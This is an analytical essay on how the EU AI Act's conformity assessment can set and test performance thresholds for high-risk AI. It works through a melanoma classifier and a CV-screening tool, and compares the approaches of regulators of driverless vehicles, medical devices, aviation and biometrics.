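Models often perform worse over time. In 2022, Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on 32 data sets from health care, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on later data. Performance degraded in 91% of the combinations of model and data set. The models were built for an experiment and didn't receive the maintenance a commercial product might, so the figure doesn't show how many products on the market are getting worse.

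Excess alerts are easier to notice than missed cases, as happened with a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarm off because changes in its patients during the pandemic were causing spurious alerts. A separate study by Andrew Wong and colleagues, published in 2021, found that the alarm had missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the same hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported at least 0.76. The alarm may have performed poorly there from the start, and hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

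Recalls provide a broader but cruder measure. Of 950 AI medical devices that US regulators had authorised by November 2024, 60 had recalls, according to a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls can have causes unrelated to the model, and undetected faults don't lead to recalls. There is no reliable estimate of how many deployed systems have degraded unnoticed.

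### When someone discovers a new failure

People may discover a weakness in a system even when neither the system nor its use has changed. A dermatologist might report that a shiny sunscreen hides the edges of moles, or an applicant might publish a trick that raises CV scores. Article 9 requires providers to review their risk management throughout the system's life and to consider risks that emerge from monitoring, so a provider can't dismiss such a discovery just because the system passed its original tests.

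Usually, only a narrow retest is needed. The melanoma company should photograph moles with and without the sunscreen, but its earlier estimate of overall recall remains valid if it came from a random sample of use. Because attacks can spread quickly, the CV firm should test a published trick within days and warn employers if it works.

The fix also changes the product. If every fix required a full new assessment, the CV firm might have to leave a known weakness open while it waited, or release the fix without one and risk objections. It should therefore plan for urgent fixes in advance, with a short list of tests that each must pass. The Schnurr paper describes a helpful model in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, where the question is whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original assessment didn't anticipate.

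### How a test set wears out

Each retest also makes its data a less reliable measure of performance. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its model, all with a true recall of 90%, and tests them on the same 200 melanomas. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 94% by luck. Reporting that score would overstate the product's recall by about four percentage points. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the overstatement is often smaller. It can also be much larger if developers look at the photographs the software missed and train the next version to recognise them.

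Reusing a test set doesn't always do much damage. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two collections of images that researchers had used for years. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other, but the best models on the old images were generally still the best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and found little sign that researchers had tuned their models to the old test sets. This is somewhat reassuring for a company choosing between models, but not for one that has to prove a recall above 90%, because it needs an accurate score.

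The melanoma company can reuse a test set for longer by keeping it away from the developers and telling them only whether a version passed. If it wants up to 20 attempts on the same 200 melanomas, it can lower the permitted number of misses from 12 to 8. If 20 versions each have a true recall of 90%, the chance that at least one passes is then below 3%, about the same as for a single attempt under the original rule. But a good product, with a true recall of 95%, would pass a given attempt only about a third of the time, compared with 80% before.

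New photographs avoid this trade-off. The company can first use each photograph of a confirmed melanoma for testing, then move it to the training data only when the company retires that test set.

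## What conformity testing can reasonably demand

The melanoma company can estimate fairly well how often its software misses a melanoma overall. For unusual kinds of melanoma, or ordinary ones photographed in unusual circumstances, it may never find enough cases. A strict assessor could insist on evidence about these conditions anyway, using this argument:

1. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently, and at an appropriate level, for its intended purpose.
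2. The intended purpose includes rare conditions, unless the provider has excluded them.
3. The provider must show before sale that the system meets the requirements.
4. The provider must therefore show before sale that the system performs adequately in each rare condition.

If this is right, the company can't sell its product until it has enough examples of every unusual kind of melanoma. The wording of the Act supports much of the argument but not all of the conclusion.

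### Whether consistent performance allows weak spots

The Act doesn't require a system to perform equally well in all conditions. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, but accepts that some will remain. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2023) analysed the 2021 draft and described Article 9 as a backup to the other requirements. The drafters assumed that a system could meet all of them and still pose risks, which the provider would then have to find and reduce to an acceptable level. A classifier can therefore comply even if it finds fewer pale melanomas than dark ones.

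But Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, so the company can't simply offset a poor result on pale melanomas with a good average. It also can't judge a risk acceptable without some idea of its size. If the company treats "missed melanoma" as a single hazard, one overall figure might be enough, but if it lists pale melanomas separately, it needs some evidence about them.

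The Act also doesn't specify how much effort a provider must make before it may call the remaining risk acceptable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the Act in line with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Schuett cites a similar proposal by Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino to judge remaining risks by weighing costs against benefits.

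This is a sensible way to run a company, but "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost. Medical device law is stricter still, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. According to the 2012 European edition of the devices' risk management standard, this left no room for economic considerations. The melanoma company would therefore have a stronger case if it argued that a further change to its software would harm patients, for example through more false alarms, than if it argued that the change would cost too much.

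Cost is a better argument against further testing. The Act doesn't require every feasible test, and proportionality, a general principle of EU law, limits what authorities can demand. If doctors worldwide diagnose only a few dozen cases of a tumour each year, an assessor can't reasonably expect a precise estimate of a system's recall for it.

### Which rare conditions count

The claim that the intended purpose includes rare conditions is hard to dispute. The company can exclude some, such as tattooed skin, but only those that a doctor can recognise in advance.

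Every photograph falls under some rare condition if it is described in enough detail. Very few photographs, for example, are taken with a particular phone on a cloudy afternoon and show a mole on the left elbow of a 43-year-old. A duty to test every rare condition would never end, so an assessor needs a reason to single one out. Good reasons include a known medical difficulty, a failure in an earlier test, a complaint about a similar product, and a trait such as skin colour that would put the same patients at a disadvantage every time.

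Even then, the number of cases needed can be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90% for one kind of melanoma, the company needs 29 cases with no misses. If this kind makes up 1% of melanomas, a random sample would have to include about 2,900 melanomas, and general practitioners would have to photograph about 1.45 million lesions to find them. A group of hospitals with 50,000 melanomas in its archives might have 500 of this kind. But if only one melanoma in 100,000 is of this kind, those archives probably contain none. Whether a demand is reasonable therefore depends on both how rare the cases are and whether they exist somewhere.

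### What the provider must show before sale

The Act clearly requires testing before sale. Monitoring afterwards is an additional duty, so a provider can't postpone all its evidence until customers have the product. The provider must demonstrate compliance in the technical documentation, using measurements, medical reasoning, tests of similar conditions and safeguards in the product. It doesn't have to provide a statistical demonstration for each condition.

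Keeping a product off the market can harm patients who go without it in the meantime. A strict assessor could coherently reply that a company that can't show its product is safe shouldn't sell it, but that position ignores this harm. In the invented test record, general practitioners without the software referred 84% of melanomas. Suppose the software finds 95% of ordinary melanomas but none of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the total. Out of 1,000 melanomas, the software would miss about 60 and the practitioners alone would miss 160.

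Software that improves the average result can still harm some patients. If practitioners would have noticed seven of the ten rare melanomas themselves, but now trust the software's all-clear, those seven patients are worse off because of it. That is a reason to warn practitioners about that kind of melanoma, or to have the app display an instruction to refer any mole that worries them, whatever its result, but it is a weak reason to withhold the software from everyone else.

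A more defensible conclusion is that the company must measure overall performance with a stated level of confidence. For each rare condition that gives specific cause for concern, it should collect what evidence it reasonably can, disclose how uncertain the result is, and add a safeguard where the evidence is limited.

### What other regimes demand

Regulators in other fields have faced the same problem for longer, and they rarely ask for proof about every rare condition.

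| Field | Test or number | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles in the EU | Fixed crash-avoidance scenarios; an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours | The regulation sets the scenarios; the manufacturer sets the overall limit |
| Medical devices in the EU | Clinical evidence, with no general minimum number of patients | The manufacturer, usually with a notified body checking |
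| Machine learning in aviation | At most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for a critical aircraft system; no fixed accuracy for a model | EASA sets the system's limit; the applicant derives the model's |
| Face recognition at automated border gates | At most 0.1% of impostors accepted and 5% of genuine travellers rejected | Frontex, the EU border agency, as a recommendation |

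For driverless vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 combines fixed tests with a target that the manufacturer chooses. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

The regulation also specifies when a vehicle must avoid another one that cuts in. For a vehicle with belted passengers that is closing in at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the minimum time to collision is

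16.7 / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 ≈ 1.64 seconds

The 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared, the 0.1 is the time the system takes to start braking, and the 0.3 is the time it takes to reach full braking. If at least this much time remains, and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, the driverless vehicle must avoid the crash whatever the environmental conditions. Legislators could set this minimum because physics determines what good brakes can achieve, but no similar formula gives the share of melanomas a classifier should find.

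The manufacturer must also generate scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations and define its own criterion for the risk that remains. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation but allows other metrics. To show that rate directly at 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a hundred vehicles 34 years of running day and night.

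Under guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, manufacturers can therefore use indirect evidence. They can simulate scenarios and weight them by how often they occur, replay recorded trips with new software, or divide a failure into parts and test each part. Suppose a crash requires the camera and the radar to miss the same obstacle, and each misses one obstacle in 3,000. If their errors are independent, both miss only one in 9 million. Testing each sensor to its own rate takes about 9,000 obstacles without a miss, while testing the two together to the combined rate takes about 27 million.

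The saving depends on the camera and radar failing independently. If fog causes 1% of the camera's misses and always blinds the radar too, the combined failure rate is about 30 times higher than it would be if the failures were independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that neglecting such dependencies can invalidate the result, and that no established method exists for adjusting probabilities measured on an earlier system. The JRC recommends combining the numbers with qualitative arguments. Sidley explains that the UN's new global rules also rely on a safety case rather than one performance figure. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules rely on a safety management system as well.

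Article 61 of the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence they need. Details of European assessments are rarely public, so American approvals give a better idea of what companies provide in practice. In the main study of MelaFind, a melanoma detector that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2011, the device found 125 of 127 melanomas among 1,632 suspicious lesions, but correctly cleared only about 10% of the others.

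In 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps general practitioners assess skin lesions. In a study of about 1,000 patients, it flagged 96% of 224 skin cancers and correctly cleared about 21% of harmless lesions. The studies included few melanomas from some groups in which the disease is less common, so the FDA allowed the device to be sold but required more testing in these groups afterwards.

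In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper asks applicants to show how well a model's performance in testing will carry over to operation. The agency also expected to limit the use of machine learning where an error could have catastrophic or hazardous effects, at least until it had more experience. Under such a limit, engineers can rely on conventional equipment to reach the lowest failure rates.

**Biometrics.** Numerical limits are most practical here, because every system does much the same job and testers know who each person is. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies biometric login components only if they wrongly accept fewer than one impostor in 10,000. It requires at least 245 test subjects, who form 29,890 pairs, almost exactly the number of failure-free tests needed under the zero-failure formula. The pairs aren't fully independent, because each person appears in 244 of them.

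A single error limit can still hide large differences between demographic groups. In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, found that the false match rates of many face recognition algorithms differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The biometric category in Annex III also excludes border gates that only confirm a traveller's claimed identity, so the clearest numerical limits apply to systems that the AI Act largely does not regulate.

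### Who should set the thresholds

Public authorities could set a fixed minimum for each use, such as 90% recall for software that helps general practitioners assess moles. Hardly anyone proposes this for every high-risk use, but Frontex and the FIDO Alliance do it for narrow tasks. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in 2021 that standards bodies shouldn't define fundamental rights, which is a reason for legislators to set limits where rights are at stake. With a fixed minimum, providers can't adjust the threshold to suit their own products, customers can compare products, and authorities can enforce the requirement without a long argument.

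Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds can't work across such different uses. Even among melanoma products, the right threshold depends on the job the software does. A minimum for recall alone would encourage companies to build software that flags nearly everything. Fixed minimums therefore make sense only where products do the same job and their errors have similar consequences. They also need to cover both missed cases and false alarms.

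Under the AI Act, providers currently set and justify their own thresholds. A provider knows its product and customers better than any legislator, so it can choose a threshold that fits the actual use. The JRC accepts this approach, and so do Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, on condition that outsiders scrutinise providers' choices. Waymo's published approach to safety relies on a structured argument rather than one pass mark.

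The provider benefits from a low threshold. A notified body can challenge the melanoma company's choice of threshold, but the CV firm can approve its own. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study AI regulation, proposed in 2024 that standards should set minimum requirements for testing and public reporting, so that the people affected could take part in the difficult ethical decisions. Publishing thresholds would help because a provider may be embarrassed by a low one when others can compare it with a competitor's.

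Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to set shared terms and minimum evidence, and standards for each field to list the disturbances that matter there, their causes and possible remedies. The European standardisation organisations would also run a public repository of tests and benchmarks, where providers could share experience and propose new methods between official updates.

A comparison of two medical studies shows why general rules may not be enough. Both used neural networks to detect disease in images. The kidney cancer researchers tested their network against six kinds of deliberate attack. The tuberculosis researchers trained theirs on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A standard that requires only "a robustness test" would let either team run the other's test and miss its own main risk.

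The JRC prefers a few general standards, with additions for particular sectors where necessary. It also wants the general standards to be clear and prescriptive, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. But the general standards on accuracy and robustness are already very late, and adding standards for each field would require many more experts. Companies may also hesitate to publish failures that competitors could use in their advertising. A repository could start sooner than the standards, but using a method from it wouldn't give a presumption of conformity, and it wouldn't determine how many missed melanomas are acceptable.

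Regulators can accept modest evidence before sale if they limit how widely a company sells its product and monitor the results. The EU has done this with driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* describes a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type and lifts it first for automated valet parking, with extra safety requirements. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Boris Babic and colleagues likewise argued that regulators of medical AI should emphasise continuous monitoring. In 2025, NICE, which advises the health service in England, recommended using a skin cancer classifier called DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence.

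This approach can provide evidence that no test before sale could. If each driverless vehicle ran for 3,000 hours a year and the manufacturer registered 1,500 more every year, the fleet would reach 30 million hours early in its fourth year. At the suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about three people would die in that time. The limit on registrations reduces the harm from an unsafe system, but it also slows evidence gathering.

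Critics can fairly object that restricted release makes the public part of an experiment. The objection is stronger when a product's failures are hard to see, as with the melanoma classifier and the CV tool. Restricted release is therefore a poor substitute for testing unless the company has a realistic way to find the product's failures.

These approaches can be combined. The rules for driverless vehicles use fixed scenarios, a target that the manufacturer justifies, and limited release. For the melanoma classifier, the best combination is probably a threshold that the company justifies, a medical standard that lists the conditions to test, and further studies after sale.

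### What to require of the melanoma classifier

An assessor could fairly require the main test described earlier, with 200 melanomas and at most 12 misses, and a separate limit on false alarms. More of the melanomas should come from general practices than in the invented record, where only 70 did. The company should also explain its thresholds by comparing them with what doctors achieve alone.

The app also needs a proper test on dark skin, because finding 16 of 20 melanomas is a poor result from a small sample. If it missed at most six of 60 new melanomas, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that recall on dark skin is above 80%. Software with a true recall of 95% on dark skin would pass this test about 97% of the time. The sample should include melanomas on palms and soles and under nails, where people with dark skin more often develop them. If the company can't find 60 melanomas,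 it could prevent the app from giving an all-clear on dark skin until it has better evidence.

The company should search hospital archives for pale melanomas and report how many it tested and how many the software found. It should also test how doctors use the product. DermaSensor's maker ran such a study with 108 physicians, who missed 18% of skin cancers without the device and 9% with it.

It would be excessive to demand 299 melanomas for every combination of conditions, a mathematical guarantee that altered pixels won't change the result, or a trial long enough to count deaths from melanoma. These requirements would delay the product for years and give doctors little information they could use.

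Article 56 of the Medical Devices Regulation lets the notified body restrict a device to certain groups of patients, or require specific studies after sale, instead of refusing it or approving it without conditions. It could, for example, approve the classifier for lighter skin and require the company to complete the test on dark skin before extending its use. That would be safer than selling it to everyone with a warning, though patients with dark skin would wait longer for any benefit.

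The main cost is finding melanomas. In the MelaFind study, about one lesion in 13 was a melanoma, and the rate was that high because doctors had already selected the lesions for biopsy. The table uses invented prices to show how much the cost depends on the source of the photographs.

| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 melanomas from specialist clinics | 2,600 lesions at €300 each | €780,000 |
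| 200 melanomas from general practices | 100,000 lesions at €300 each | €30 million |
| 60 archived melanomas on dark skin | €500 each, from several countries | €30,000 |
| Study of doctors using the software | 40 doctors for five hours at €150 an hour | €30,000 |

Requiring every melanoma to come from an unselected general practice patient would therefore be excessive. The company could take most of them from clinics that receive referrals from general practitioners, and ask those practitioners to take the photographs before the patient goes to the clinic. Medical device law would also require much of this evidence, so the AI Act accounts for only part of the cost.

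Even so, a bill approaching €1 million could deter a small company. In a position paper, the European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) complains that certifying medical software is too complex, slow and expensive, and could delay patients' access to new products. Its members develop such software, so they have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. Publicly held collections of test photographs, which assessors keep secret from developers, could spread the cost over many companies.

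The notified body's role could still change. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposed reform of medical device law. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. In *Medizinprodukte*, it also criticised the member states' position for reducing independent checks. Its members earn money from these checks, but having fewer checks would also make it easier for the melanoma company to choose a low threshold without anyone objecting.

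### What to require of the CV-screening tool

An assessor should hold the CV firm only to the claim discussed earlier, that its tool ranks applications much as recruiters would. It would be excessive to make the firm follow rejected applicants through their careers to test the broader claim that the tool picks the best people.

The firm could test this claim by having two recruiters assess each of 500 applications without seeing the tool's scores. It could then compare the tool's agreement with the recruiters to their agreement with each other. It should also change the names and layouts on applications, include applications with foreign degrees, and have outsiders try to raise scores with hidden text.

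New York City already requires one further test. Since 2023, employers who use automated hiring tools covered by its Local Law 144 have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose the tool shortlists 68 of 600 men and 32 of 400 women:

(32/400) / (68/600) = 8% / 11.3% ≈ 0.71

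The New York law sets no pass mark, but US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one such vacancy in twelve. If the same rates appeared across ten vacancies of this size, chance would be very unlikely to explain them. The ratio still wouldn't show whether the tool was unfair or the applicants' qualifications differed, so the firm would have to investigate further. An assessor can fairly require the ratio and an explanation of any large gap, but shouldn't treat 0.8 as an automatic pass.

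These tests are cheap compared with a medical study, and the firm can't plausibly call them unaffordable. At five minutes per reading and €50 an hour, the recruiters' assessments would cost about €4,200. Two outside testers working for four weeks at €800 a day would cost €32,000. Running the changed-name tests on a computer would cost very little.

A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Many companies already have such a system, and the estimate predates the final law and its standards. But for a small firm without one, the paperwork could cost several times as much as the tests. An assessor should therefore accept a short file if it contains the thresholds, the data and the results.

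It is still possible that nobody will ask to see this file. In a 2024 study of New York's law, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers have considerable discretion over whether it covers their tools. But it suggests that relying on companies largely to apply rules to themselves is risky. EU market surveillance authorities could reduce this risk by demanding the test files of a few randomly chosen CV tools every year, without waiting for complaints from applicants who don't know why they were rejected.
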